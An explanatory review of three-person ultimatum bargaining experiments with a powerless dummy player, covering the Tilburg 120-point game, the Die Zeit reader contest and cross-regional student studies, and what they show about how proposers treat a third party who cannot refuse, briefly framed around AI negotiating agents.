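# Bargaining games with a powerless third player, and what AI agents give to people who cannot refuse

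## The ultimatum game and its powerless third player

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment in which a proposer (X) suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder (Y) accepts or refuses. Both receive the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. The three-person version adds a dummy player (Z), who receives whatever the proposal sets aside for them and makes no decisions. Experimenters use this version to find out whether bargainers leave any money to someone who cannot block the deal.

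AI agents that buy, sell or negotiate for a user raise the same question, because the other side can refuse a bad deal but a third person affected by it often cannot. An agent that needs only good terms for its user and the other side's consent has no bargaining reason to leave that third person anything.

### Fairness or fear of refusal

The German economist Werner Güth published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982 with Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze. Psychologists had already run experiments in which one person alone decided how to divide a reward, and many people had divided it fairly. Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that Güth wanted to see whether people would still be fair in the simplest possible bargaining situation, where the recipient also has one move.

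If both players cared only about their own money, Y would accept any positive offer, and X, foreseeing this, would offer the smallest amount the rules allow. In Güth and Kocher's survey, proposers instead offer 40 to 50% of the money on average, and the most common offer is exactly half. Responders almost always accept such offers. They accept smaller offers less often, and the acceptance rate quickly approaches zero below 20%. The refusals are harder to explain by selfishness than the generous offers are, since a responder who turns down 15% gives up money to leave the proposer with nothing.

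None of this refutes game theory itself. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) point out in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* that the theory gives each player preferences over outcomes, but its axioms do not require those preferences to concern only the player's own share. Selfishness is an extra assumption that economists added for convenience and later came to treat as part of the theory.

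The refusals show that responders care about more than their own money. The offers are harder to interpret. A proposer may offer half because they believe it is right, or because they care only about their own earnings and expect responders to refuse low offers. Suppose an offer of 20 out of 100 has an even chance of acceptance. The proposer then earns 40 on average, less than the 50 from a safe equal split. Güth and Kocher report that, at the refusal rates observed in experiments, proposers earn the most by offering about 40% or half.

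One way to separate fairness from fear of refusal is to remove the veto, the responder's power to stop the division from taking effect. In the dictator game, X divides the money and the recipient cannot refuse, so fear of refusal cannot explain what X gives. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran both games with real payments and found significantly different outcomes. They concluded that fairness alone cannot explain what proposers do in the ultimatum game. The result held when they doubled the money.

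Güth and Kocher have a reservation about this comparison because it changes two things at once. A responder who refuses an offer blocks the deal and also tells the proposer that the offer was unacceptable. In most dictator experiments, the recipient has to take the gift and the proposer never learns what the recipient thought of it, so a drop in giving might come from the loss of the veto or the loss of feedback. They would rather compare the ultimatum game with a version in which recipients can turn down their own share, and the proposer hears about it but keeps the proposer's share regardless.

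### A third person who shares the responder's money

Another approach keeps the veto and adds a person who lacks it. Harmen Oppewal and Elena Tougareva tried an early form of this in Linz, Austria, in August 1990, and described it in *A three-person ultimatum game to investigate effects of differences in need* (1992). One player, X, offered another player, Y, a share of 300 Austrian schillings, then about 25 US dollars. If Y accepted, Y kept 10%, 50% or 90% of the offer, depending on the round, and had to pass the rest to a third person. They thought of Y as an agent, such as the representative of a firm, and of the third person as the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts.

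Their 24 participants were students at a summer school, half of them from Eastern Europe and half from the West. Everyone there knew that the Eastern Europeans had little money, so a player's region served as a measure of need. With no third person in the game, proposers offered on average 37.5% of the sum. With a third person they offered 48%. (The paper gives the increase as 20.3%, but its own means put the rise in the offer at about 28%; the lower figure results from dividing the difference by what proposers kept.)

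The extra money may reflect concern for the third person, but a selfish proposer who feared refusal would also offer more. Responders were much more demanding when they could keep only a tenth of an accepted offer, presumably because they had little to lose by refusing. They let X keep at most 178.50 schillings on average, against 225.60 when they could keep nine tenths. The way offers varied with the sharing rule gives one hint of fairness. Proposers kept least when Y and the third person shared equally, the only one of the three rules under which all three people could end up with the same amount. If proposers had been responding only to the risk of refusal, they would have kept least at the 10% share. But the gap between those two cases was only 5.40 schillings among twelve proposers, and the analysis assumed that each person's answers to different rounds were independent once personal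 averages had been removed. The third person's need had no detectable effect on anyone's decisions.

The more serious limitation is the fixed sharing rule. X chose a single number, and the third person's income rose and fell with Y's. X therefore could not win Y's consent by giving Y more and the third person less, and a study of powerless people needs to include that temptation.

Oppewal and Tougareva also used the strategy method, which recurs in later work. They asked each responder in advance to accept or refuse every possible offer, in eleven steps from 0 to 300 schillings, and then applied the answer that matched X's actual offer. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, credit the method to the economist Reinhard Selten in 1967 and value it because it reveals how responders would treat offers that proposers rarely make. A quicker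 alternative is to ask only for the lowest acceptable offer, assuming that anyone who accepts one offer accepts all higher ones. Two responders in Linz violated that assumption by refusing an offer of the entire sum. A single threshold is also inadequate when a third player's share can vary separately, because a responder may accept 40 points when Z also gets 40 but refuse 40 when Z gets 5.

### The game with 120 points

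In *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (1993), Güth and Eric van Damme, a game theorist at Tilburg University, removed the link between the two shares. In their game, X proposes three amounts (x, y, z), one for each player. The amounts must add up to 120 points, which were worth 12 Dutch guilders. Each amount must be a positive multiple of 5, which leaves 253 possible divisions.

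Y then receives a message showing all three proposed amounts, only y, or only z, depending on the version of the game. Y accepts or refuses the proposal based on that message. If Y accepts, X receives x, Y receives y and Z receives z. If Y refuses, all three get nothing. Z learns the result afterwards. To keep the Z players busy, the experimenters had them check the other participants' earnings.

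The third share helps separate fairness from fear of refusal within a single game, which a comparison between two separate games could do only indirectly. X may raise y because Y seems to deserve a good share, and also because Y might refuse. Z cannot refuse, so only fairness or some other form of goodwill gives X a direct reason to raise z. X may also have an indirect reason, the suspicion that Y will refuse on Z's behalf. The version in which Y sees only y removes this indirect reason, because Y cannot react to z without knowing it.

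A proposal such as (65, 50, 5) therefore shows something about X's motives that an offer of 50 in the two-person game does not. If X had given Y 50 points out of fairness to everyone, X should have given Z a similar amount. Güth and van Damme found that neither proposers nor responders showed much concern for Z. Güth and Kocher later regretted that the design made Z "not only choiceless but also voiceless." Z could not reject even Z's own share, and so could not tell X that it was an insult.

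### What selfish players would do

The selfish benchmark is the division to expect if all three players care only about their own money. Game theorists derive it by backward induction, solving the last decision first and working back to the start.

Y decides last. Y receives y, which must be at least 5, by accepting and nothing by refusing. A selfish Y therefore accepts any proposal the rules allow, whatever numbers the message contains, because even a Y who knows nothing else about y knows this minimum. The minimum also removes an awkward case from the two-person game, where a responder offered zero is indifferent between accepting and refusing.

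X moves first and can foresee that Y will accept any offer. X therefore keeps as much as possible by giving Y and Z the minimum of 5 each, which leaves x = 120 − 5 − 5 = 110. The benchmark is (110, 5, 5), in which X takes almost 92% of the money. Y's veto is worth nothing here because X knows that a selfish Y will never use it, so Y gets exactly as much as the powerless Z.

Reaching this single answer requires backward induction. Suppose Y could commit in advance to refusing everything except (40, 40, 40). X's best reply would be to propose the equal split, and Y's best reply to that proposal would be to accept it. Neither player could gain by changing plans alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, and the same argument works for any of the 253 divisions. Backward induction rules out these equilibria because they rest on threats that a selfish Y would not carry out, such as refusing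 an offer of 5.

### Why Z is a "dummy"

The word "dummy" comes from cooperative game theory, which leaves aside who moves when and studies what each group of players could secure by acting together. A player is a dummy if joining a group never changes what that group can secure. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, adds the usual conclusion that dummy players should receive nothing.

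If we ignore the 5-point minimum, Z fits the definition exactly. X cannot secure anything alone because Y may refuse the proposal, and neither can Y, who cannot make one. Adding Z to either of them does not help. X and Y together can secure all 120 points, with or without Z. If v is the number of points a group can secure, then v(XY) = v(XYZ) = 120, and v is zero for every other group.

The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, turns such a list into a division. The players are imagined entering a room one at a time, and each gets credit for the value they add to the group already there. A player's share is their average credit over every possible order of arrival. Three players can arrive in six orders. Y completes the pair and gets the credit of 120 in XYZ, XZY and ZXY, and X does so in YXZ, YZX and ZYX. Z never adds anything. X and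 Y each average 3 × 120 / 6 = 60, so the Shapley value is (60, 60, 0).

The general formula for player i, in a game with n players, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over all groups C that do not contain i, and |C| is the number of players in C. For X only two groups matter. Joining Y alone adds 120 with weight 1/6, and joining Y and Z adds 120 with weight 2/6, which gives 20 + 40 = 60.

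Shapley justifies the formula with three axioms, and *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) proves that no other rule satisfies all three. Two of them are enough to determine the split in this game. The carrier axiom requires the players who affect any coalition's value to divide the whole sum among themselves, so dummies get zero. Symmetry requires interchangeable players to receive equal shares, and X and Y are interchangeable if we ignore the order of moves. The third axiom, linearity, applies to combinations of games.

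Narahari calls the Shapley value a reasonable or fair way to divide gains, given the players' strategic positions. On that view, paying Z nothing is not unjust, because rewards follow contributions and Z contributes nothing. The argument for the equal split, (40, 40, 40), is that nobody in the laboratory contributed anything, since the experimenter supplied the money and X and Y owe their importance to the roles they happened to hold. Güth and Kocher think that participants in the two-person game reason in much this way, treating the sum as a windfall to be shared equally. When players had to buy their roles at auction, and proposers paid about twice as much as responders, equal splits nearly vanished and responders' shares moved towards a third. People seem to adjust what they consider a fair share to what someone has put in. The Shapley value and the equal split disagree on whether holding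 a veto counts as putting something in.

| Division | X | Y | Z | What determines a player's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish benchmark | 110 | 5 | 5 | Own gain, with X moving first |
| Shapley value | 60 | 60 | 0 | What the player adds to each group |
| Equal split | 40 | 40 | 40 | Being one of three people |

The rules do not allow X to propose the Shapley value, because Z must get at least 5 points. The closest legal proposals are (60, 55, 5) and (55, 60, 5). Both are power coalitions, divisions in which X and Y share nearly everything and Z gets the minimum. Y would get 5 points under selfishness, 60 under the Shapley value and 40 under an equal split, so the amount for Y distinguishes all three yardsticks. The amount for Z hardly distinguishes selfishness from the Shapley value, but any z well above 5 is more than either would give.

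## How proposers divide the money when only one player can refuse

Güth and van Damme ran their 120-point game over four consecutive evenings with 216 undergraduates at Tilburg University, most of them economics students. They published the final article in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in 1998. Their 1993 working paper describes the design and the main averages, but it is an early draft, and one comparison has a note to check whether the difference is significant.

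### The sessions in Tilburg

Each student received a code, made some preliminary decisions and then joined one of three groups in different rooms. The code fixed the student's role as X, Y or Z for the whole session. In each round, X wrote down a division, and the experimenters took a sheet of paper with the message to Y, who wrote YES or NO on it. The experimenters then filled in the rest of the sheet and passed it on, so by the end of the round all three players knew the full division and Y's answer. No student played with the same person twice. The students received their earnings privately, in cash.

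The three conditions differed in the message Y received: full information, y-only or z-only. X, Y and Z all knew which condition applied.

Half of the students played nine rounds, cycling through the full-information, y-only and z-only conditions in that order. The other half played six rounds under a single condition, with 36 students in each. The cycling sessions show how the same proposer reacts when Y's information changes, and the constant sessions show how people behave without another condition to compare with their own. Güth and van Damme expected behaviour to be much the same in both formats once the participants had some practice.

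### What X gave to Y and Z

The table shows approximate average proposals in the later rounds. The amounts for X are what remains of the 120 points.

| What Y saw before deciding | X | Y | Z | Refusals in the cycling sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three amounts | about 70 | close to 40 | about 10 | 1 of 108 |
| Only y | about 75 | about 40 | almost 5, the minimum | 3 of 108 |
| Only z | most of the money | less than Z | more than when Y saw only y | 18 of 108 |

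With full information, the selfish benchmark was (110, 5, 5). On average, proposers offered Y about 35 points more than the rules required, but offered Z only about 5 more.

In the y-only condition, Y still received about a third of the money, but Z's share dropped almost to the minimum and X kept the difference. Z was equally powerless in both conditions, so a proposer who gave out of concern for Z would have had no reason to give Z less.

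The z-only condition reversed the positions of Y and Z. Z's average was higher than Y's throughout, even though only Y could block the deal. In the first rounds, Y averaged 11.67 points in the cycling sessions and 17.50 in the constant ones, and Y's average later fell to similarly low levels in both. The veto was of little use to Y because Y had to decide without knowing their own share, so X could cut that share without affecting the decision.

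Proposers earned more when the responder lacked full information, even though responders refused more often. A proposer who kept 95 points and was refused one time in six would earn about 79 points on average. With full information, a proposer who kept 70 and was almost never refused would earn just under 70.

With full information, Y and Z in Tilburg together received about 50 of the 120 points. The average two-person offers in the survey by Güth and Kocher would amount to 48 to 60 points. X therefore kept roughly what a proposer normally keeps, and Z's 10 points seem to have come out of the responder's usual share. This comparison is rough because the averages come from different experiments. It fits the summary in *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game* (Otto and Dittmer, 2019) that a passive dummy does not fundamentally change the bargaining between proposer and responder. However,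 Y appears to do somewhat worse than a responder in a game without a dummy.

### Practice made proposers less generous

X's average demand rose with experience in all three conditions and in both formats. Y's share stayed at about a third whenever Y could see it, so X mainly cut the amounts that Y could not see. In the y-only condition, z moved towards 5 over the rounds. In the z-only condition, y fell, most clearly in the constant sessions. The working paper attributes these trends to experience, stronger monetary incentives or both, and does not separate their effects.

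The speed of the change is unusual for an ultimatum game. Binmore, Roth and Samuelson note in the retrospective by van Damme and colleagues that behaviour in the two-person game hardly changes over the ten or so rounds that experiments typically allow. They argue that people adjust slowly when they start close to an equilibrium, even one that backward induction rules out. The refusals in Tilburg suggest why some amounts changed faster than others. A proposer who cuts a visible y soon meets refusals and learns to stop, while one who cuts a hidden z earns more and meets no resistance.

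The two formats differed more than Güth and van Damme had expected. Proposers in the constant sessions demanded more than cycling proposers when Y saw the full division or only y, and less when Y saw only z. Cycling proposers thus adapted more strongly to what Y could see. The explanation in the working paper is that people who meet all three conditions have to think about how they differ, and so come to understand the strategic possibilities better. (Güth and van Damme add that this could be why firms like to hire managers who have held many different jobs, which is a great deal to draw from six rounds of one game and nine of another.)

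On average, proposers in the constant y-only sessions kept more than cycling proposers did in y-only rounds. The researchers had also considered that guilt might lead the constant y-only proposers to keep less. A cycling proposer who gave Z the minimum in a y-only round could hope that Z would do better in the next round, when Y would see z, but a proposer who always played under the y-only condition could not. Van Damme wrote in the retrospective that his work on the three-person game had convinced him of the importance of context. The gap between the formats is a good example, because the rules of a single round were identical in both.

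### When responders refused

Responders refused 39 of 540 proposals, or about 7%. The rate was similar in the two formats, with 22 refusals in 324 plays in the cycling sessions and 17 in 216 in the constant ones. The refusals were spread across 28 of the 72 responders, 20 of whom refused only once.

In the cycling sessions, responders refused mostly when Y saw only z. They refused 18 of the 108 proposals in that condition, or one in six, compared with three of 108 when Y saw only y and one of 108 under full information. In the constant sessions, refusal rates were nearly equal across conditions, and only five of the 17 refusals came when Y saw only z. One responder made three of those five.

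Kagel and Wolfe (2000), in *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, summarise the 1998 article as showing that responders with full information virtually never refused. The cycling sessions support this, but the constant sessions fit it less well, because the full-information and y-only groups together had 12 refusals in 144 plays, about half of them in each group.

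When Y could judge the offer, responders refused in much the same way as in the two-person game. They rejected only proposals in which y was low relative to x, but they accepted other proposals that were equally low, and Güth and van Damme could not explain why. According to Kagel and Wolfe, no responder refused an offer of a third or more. Responders in the two-person game often refuse offers below 40%, so a third of the money seems to have been easier to accept when three people were sharing it.

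The z-only refusals are harder to explain, because Y did not know what was on offer. Y may have felt there was little to lose by refusing, since the expected share was perhaps 5 or 10 points, worth half a guilder to a guilder. Responders may also have refused occasionally to keep proposers modest in later rounds. Such a refusal would benefit other responders more than the one who refused, since nobody met the same proposer again.

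Güth and van Damme also checked whether responders refused because they resented earlier treatment. Eleven of the 18 z-only refusals in the cycling sessions could have been reactions to an earlier z-only round. In ten of these cases, Y's previous amount in that condition had been below 15 points, and in nine it had been 5. However, low amounts were so common in the z-only condition that many responders who accepted must have had the same experience, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. In the constant sessions, bad experience could explain only one of the five cases. They suggested repeating the experiment without telling Y the full division after each round, so that responders would not learn how badly proposers had treated them.

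### What a larger amount for Z meant

Z received more when Y saw only Z's share than when Y saw only Y's own share. Based on which proposals responders refused, Güth and van Damme reject the explanation that responders protected Z and proposers gave way to them.

Responders in the z-only condition refused both low and high values of z, whereas a responder who wanted to protect Z would refuse only low ones. Refusing a proposal that gives Z 30 points takes those points away from Z, so it does not protect Z. The refusal can make sense if Y uses z to guess the value of y.

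The guess is difficult because the same z can come with very different values of y. If Y sees that Z is to receive 40 points, the proposal may be the equal split, (40, 40, 40), or it may be (75, 5, 40). A very low z is easier to interpret, since a proposer who lets Y see that Z gets only 5 points has probably not been generous with the amount Y cannot see. Güth and van Damme think that responders took very low values of z as a sign of greed and values between 20 and 40 as a false show of generosity.

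X therefore had a reason to give Z somewhat more than the minimum, since that might reassure Y. Giving much more would leave fewer points for X and Y and might arouse suspicion. In the z-only condition of the constant sessions, the amounts for Z varied widely, which suggests that some proposers thought a low z was safer and others a high one.

The evidence against protection is stronger than the evidence for this particular account of suspicion. The two formats together produced only 23 refusals in the z-only condition, and nobody observed what the responders were thinking. Some may have refused a high z out of envy, because they did not want an inactive player to earn more than they did. Riedl and Výrašteková later found responders of this kind in a game with two active responders, where some refused proposals that gave the other responder too much. Neither suspicion nor envy involves concern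 for Z's welfare.

The full-information condition is a more direct test because Y could see exactly how much Z would get. Here too, experienced responders never refused purely for Z's sake. Kagel and Wolfe quote the 1998 article's finding that no refusal could be attributed to a low share for Z.

Proposers seem to have thought that Y might refuse if Z's amount was visibly tiny, because they gave Z about 10 points when Y could see z and about 5 when Y could not. They evidently considered the risk small, since they gave Y four times as much as Z. Experienced responders did not refuse for this reason, so the extra 5 points were unnecessary with them.

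### Fairness and monitoring

Güth and van Damme conclude that proposers have no intrinsic interest in a fair result, and that fairness is a social norm people follow only when somebody can monitor them. This fits well with the amounts proposers gave Y, which were about 40 points when Y could check and very little when Y could not.

But "monitor" has a narrower meaning here than usual, because it must refer to someone who sees an amount while they can still refuse the division. All three players learned the full division at the end of every round, so a proposer who gave Z 5 points in a y-only round knew that both Y and Z would soon find out. If being seen to be unfair had been enough to restrain proposers, it should have restrained them in every condition. The conditions differed in whether Y saw an amount while Y could still refuse, and the restraint came from that. Disapproval after the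 event had little force because the players were in different rooms and never met the same partner again. It might matter more between people who know each other.

Even this narrower kind of monitoring did little for Z. With full information, Y saw Z's share in time to punish X for it, but Z still received only about 10 points. Y's own share was safe because Y could see it, could refuse and was willing to refuse over it, but Y was not willing to refuse over Z's share. Monitoring by a person with a veto therefore protects a third party only if that person objects to how the third party is treated.

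Proposers also may not have been following a norm. A selfish proposer who expects Y to refuse greedy proposals would give Y 40 points when Y can see the amount and 5 when Y cannot, just as a reluctant follower of a fairness norm would. Responders provide better evidence for a norm, because they gave up substantial amounts to refuse proposals they considered too greedy. Güth and van Damme make this point when they deny that their results are a victory for pure strategic calculation.

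The claim that proposers have no intrinsic interest in fairness is too strong if it means all proposers, at least in the full-information condition, because the average could include a fair-minded minority. If one proposer in seven gave Z 40 points and the rest gave 5, the average would be 10, about what Z received. With the y-only average of 6 points, only one proposer in 35 could have given Z 40 if the rest gave 5. Any proposers who would have shared equally with Z under full information had apparently stopped, or almost stopped, by the later y-only rounds.

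Other experiments give reason to expect such a minority. Kagel and Wolfe note that more than half of the dictators studied by Forsythe and colleagues gave something when dividing 5 or 10 dollars. In the y-only condition, X is effectively a dictator towards Z, because nobody can react to z in time. The 5-point minimum may explain part of the contrast, since it forced every proposer to make a small gift and so hid anyone who would have made one freely. X had also just given Y a third of the money and may have felt that this was generous enough.

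People also differ in why they make fair offers. *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining* (2004) reports two experiments designed to separate bargainers who want to be fair from those who make fair offers only to increase their own earnings. Social value orientation, the weight a person generally gives to their own and other people's outcomes, played an important part. Güth and van Damme had similarly expected altruists to demand less as proposers and be quicker to punish greed as responders, but their main conclusions rest on averages over all participants.

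### Small stakes, repeated rounds and one university

Each round was worth 12 guilders, between six and seven US dollars at the time, for three people to share. An extra 5 points for Z cost X only half a guilder, but most proposers did not offer it when Y could not see z. The experiment does not show whether proposers would treat Z differently at higher stakes. People who will not give up half a guilder for a stranger might be no kinder with larger sums. But larger sums also matter more to the person who goes without, so a proposer who ignores Z over a guilder might not do so over a month's rent.

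Higher stakes could also change how Y behaves. The encyclopedia article *Ultimatum game* cites work by Andersen and colleagues in which players refused unfair offers less often as the sum grew. If that were also true with three players, Y's veto would be a weaker threat and X could risk giving Y less. Z's share couldn't fall much, because it is already close to the minimum.

Participants played six or nine times, and proposers became greedier as they went, so the averages depend on which rounds are counted. The later rounds show what people do once they have learned how responders react, so they are the right guide to a buyer or negotiator who makes similar deals every day. The earlier, more generous rounds are more relevant to someone who faces such a choice once. X's demands were still rising when the sessions ended, so the final averages may not show where behaviour would have settled.

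The 540 plays provide less evidence than 540 independent plays would. The constant sessions had only twelve proposers in each condition, split between two groups, and each made six proposals. Responders who met a greedy proposer in one round may have responded differently to other proposers in the next, so the plays within a group were not independent. The broad pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance, because X demanded least under full information, more when Y saw only y, and most when Y saw only z, at every level of experience and in both formats. Small differences between the formats are less certain.

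All the participants came from one Dutch university, and most studied economics. Average offers in the two-person game vary between societies, from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 57% among the Lamalera of Indonesia, according to the retrospective by van Damme and colleagues. Some Machiguenga participants saw their role and the amount they received as the result of a lottery, and accepted almost any offer. In a society with that view of the game, Y's veto would give Y little advantage over Z.

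Some evidence suggests that proposers outside Tilburg also neglect the powerless player. Riedl and Výrašteková describe an experiment by Okada and Riedl in which a proposer could exclude one of two responders from the bargaining. Proposers readily did so when they could earn more by doing so, and the remaining responder did not punish them. How much proposers neglect the powerless player may still depend on who is playing. Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008), in *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, studied whether geographic or social distance between the players matters. They used a three-person game with a powerless player in which only the proposer knew how much money there was to divide, and drew the players from either one or three groups of participants. They attributed the behaviour mainly to strategic play and concern for others. *Bargaining Outside the Lab* reports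 on the three-person game played by newspaper readers.

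## How the neglect varies with who plays and how they are asked

Proposers in Tilburg gave Z about 8% of the money even when the responder could see Z's share. Readers of the German weekly *Die Zeit* gave Z about 24% in a similar game, which Werner Güth, Carsten Schmidt and Matthias Sutter ran and reported in *Bargaining Outside the Lab*. The readers were a different group of people and also faced the decision in a different form.

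### How newspaper readers divided 1,200 marks

The sum was DM 1,200, about 614 euros, and X could choose among 18 ways of dividing it. The newspaper described the three players as brothers. Each reader decided both as X and as Y, and had only a tiny chance of receiving any money. Of the 5,558 people who entered, 5,211 made valid decisions. (The published article gives the number of participants as 5,132.)

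Among the readers, 54.9% proposed the equal split of DM 400 each, 16.8% proposed the power coalition (600, 500, 100), and 9.1% chose the selfish benchmark.

A majority of the readers proposed an equal split, while most of the others gave Z not much more than the minimum of DM 100. Z received roughly DM 288 on average, but the equal splits alone account for about DM 220 of that, so the readers who did not propose an equal split must have given Z only about DM 150 on average, or 13% of the money.

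As responders, 96.7% of the readers accepted the equal split, but only about two thirds accepted the power coalition. The rest turned down DM 500, DM 100 more than their equal share. In Tilburg, no responder had refused an offer of a third or more.

For any given y, readers accepted most often when z was near the equal share, and less often when Z got much less or much more. The refusals at low z may reflect concern for Z, but they may also reflect objections to X's greed, because when y is fixed, every mark that Z loses goes to X. Greed cannot explain the refusals at high z, where X kept less. Some readers apparently did not want Z to get more than they did.

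These refusals made neglecting Z expensive. They lowered the average payoff a proposer could expect from choosing the power coalition to DM 389.40, against DM 386.80 for the equal split. The difference of DM 2.60 is too small to mean much, because even with about 5,200 responders, sampling error in the acceptance rate alone could move the power coalition's figure by DM 8 in either direction.

So a selfish reader who guessed the acceptance rates correctly would have had almost no reason to prefer one proposal to the other. If the reader also disliked risk, the equal split was better, because it offered a nearly certain DM 400 instead of a two-in-three chance of DM 600. This makes the popularity of the equal split weaker evidence of kindness than it first appears.

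### Age, gender, medium and economics

The readers' choices varied fairly regularly with who they were and how they replied. Güth, Schmidt and Sutter (2003) report in *A contest in the German weekly "Die Zeit" as a scientific experiment* that, at one extreme, young men with a university degree who took part over the internet tended to maximise their own payoff, while at the other, older women who replied by mail or fax preferred fair solutions.

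According to *Will you accept without knowing what?*, an article on a related game, the newspaper results showed that older readers made fairer offers and refused offers more often. The trend is less clear among children. The same article cites one study in which generosity fell with age, and another in which it rose with age once the researchers had controlled for the children's size.

Readers who took part over the internet were more selfish than those who used mail or fax. However, readers chose the medium themselves, and Goerg and colleagues attribute the difference to self-selection, with more socially minded people preferring mail and fax. An experiment would have to assign the medium at random to test whether it has an effect of its own.

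Being a student seems to have mattered less. According to *Bargaining Outside the Lab*, students in the laboratory made decisions rather similar to those of the newspaper participants. But an economics class in Frankfurt behaved very differently. Only 10.4% proposed the equal split, and Z received 12.8% on average.

This class differed from the readers mainly in how many people chose an equal split. Among those who didn't, Z's average share was similarly low in both groups, at about 10% in the class and 13% among the readers.

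The class may have attracted people who were already more interested in their own earnings, or economics courses may have taught them to see the game as a problem of maximising money. Comparing one class with a newspaper's readers cannot separate these explanations. Z did worst in this class and in Tilburg, where the participants were also mostly economics students.

General attitudes towards other people's welfare also matter in network exchange experiments, where people bargain with those they are linked to and the structure of the network makes some of them more powerful than others. *Offers beyond the negotiating dyad* reports that, when participants had the option, they gave third members of the network 10% of the value on average. Those with stronger social value orientations gave more.

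### Students in Germany, Israel and Palestine

Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2007), in *Interregional diversity of fairness concerns*, tested the effect of distance by running one set of games only among students in Jena and another that linked students in Jena, Berlin and Bonn over the internet. Goerg and colleagues (2008) included these games and added a third set, linking Jena with the Hebrew University in Israel and Bethlehem University in Palestine. The two papers cover 243 students in total, but 135 of them appear in both, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

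The sum was 120 points with 75% probability and 80 points otherwise. Each point was worth 20 US cents, so the three players had $24 or $16 to share. X proposed one division for each sum, choosing from 16 options for the larger and nine for the smaller. Y saw the amounts for Y and Z but never learned the total. If Y and Z were offered 20 points each, X could therefore be keeping either 40 points or 80.

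Every student made proposals as X and answered all 16 possible offers as Y. The computer assigned the roles of X, Y and Z at random only afterwards, and paid the students accordingly. They played once, so they could not learn from other people's refusals. Unlike in Tilburg, the rules allowed X to give Z nothing.

The table shows average proposals as shares of the total. The closest comparison in Tilburg is the full-information condition, because Y could always see what Z would get.

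| Where X studied | Where Y and Z studied | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jena | Jena | 52% | 29% | 20% |
| Jena | Berlin and Bonn | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Berlin | Bonn and Jena | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Bonn | Berlin and Jena | 46% | 35% | 19% |
| Jena | Israel and Palestine | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Israel | Jena and Palestine | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Palestine | Jena and Israel | 48% | 29% | 23% |

Z received between 15% and 23%, about two to three times the share in Tilburg. When dividing the larger sum, 32% of the students proposed an equal split. Their next most common choice was (60, 40, 20), which the researchers call the power hierarchy because the shares follow the players' bargaining power. Only 12% tried to keep 100 points or more.

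The 2007 paper sorts proposers into types by their average offers. In the games between German cities, 16% of proposers still belonged to a type that divided the money between X and Y and gave Z nothing, while nobody in the local games in Jena belonged to that type. Distance may not explain the difference, because the games between cities also included students from Berlin and Bonn, and only 27 students played the local version.

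The students in Jena provide a better test because they took part in all three sets of games. They gave Z 20% when everyone was from Jena, 19% when the others were elsewhere in Germany, and 21% when the others were in Israel and Palestine. Distance made no significant difference to what they gave Z, gave Y, or kept.

The design is less suited to detecting prejudice against a particular group. Each game had one player at each of three sites, so a proposer in Berlin who faced a Y in Bonn always had a Z in Jena. If the proposer gave Y more, this could mean favouring Bonn or neglecting Jena. Goerg and colleagues found no systematic pattern of this kind among proposers, but they call for further research before ruling out discrimination.

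The proposer's own university seems to have mattered more than the location of the other players. In the German games, students in Bonn claimed about 9 percentage points less than those in Berlin, and the difference was split roughly equally between Y and Z. The differences in Z's share are less certain, because there were only 36 students at each site in the linked games and individual proposals varied widely. A gap of 4 or 5 points between two sites could easily be chance.

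The 23% figure for Palestine needs particular caution. As responders, the Palestinian students refused between 33% and 64% of offers that gave Y 60 points or more, even though these offers were very favourable to them. Goerg and colleagues doubt that a strong sense of fairness explains the refusals, since the same students did not propose especially equal splits. One explanation they consider is that the students did not believe the experiment was real. If so, the students may not have been serious about their generosity to Z either.

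### What generosity to Z cost the proposer

The German responders' answers help show whether proposers had a selfish reason to give Z something. The next table gives the percentage of students in each city who refused various offers. The second column shows what X would have kept from the smaller or the larger sum. Y could work out both amounts but did not always know which one applied.

| Offer to Y and Z | Kept by X | Berlin | Bonn | Jena |
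|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 60 or 100 | 47% | 53% | 32% |
| 20 and 20 | 40 or 80 | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| 20 and 40 | 20 or 60 | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| 40 and 0 | 40 or 80 | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| 40 and 20 | 20 or 60 | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| 40 and 40 | 40 | 3% | 3% | 0% |

When Y was to get 20 points, refusals were lowest if Z also got 20 and rose again if Z got 40. The newspaper readers had shown a similar pattern.

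X would keep the same amount under the offers of 20 and 20 and of 40 and 0. The second offer gave Y twice as much, but students in Bonn and Jena refused it more often, and those in Berlin refused the two about equally. Resentment of X's share cannot explain this, so at least some responders preferred to receive less themselves if Z also received something. The 2007 paper classifies 22% of responders in the local games and 17% in the games between cities as showing solidarity with Z, meaning that they required a positive amount for both Y and Z.

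In both papers' regressions, responders refused more often when Z got nothing. In the 2007 paper, they were also more likely to refuse offers that could have come from either sum. In the 2008 paper, responders in the games between German cities were less likely to refuse such offers, although most of the data are the same. The statistical models differ, and with only 16 possible offers it is hard to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the amounts, so the raw refusal rates are a safer guide.

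Goerg and colleagues also calculated which proposals would have earned X the most, given how the responders answered. For the larger sum, the best proposal in both sets of German games was (80, 20, 20). A completely selfish proposer who could predict the responders' answers would have given Z a sixth of the money, close to what Z received on average. In the games with Israel and Palestine, the best proposal was (100, 10, 10), which gave Z half as much.

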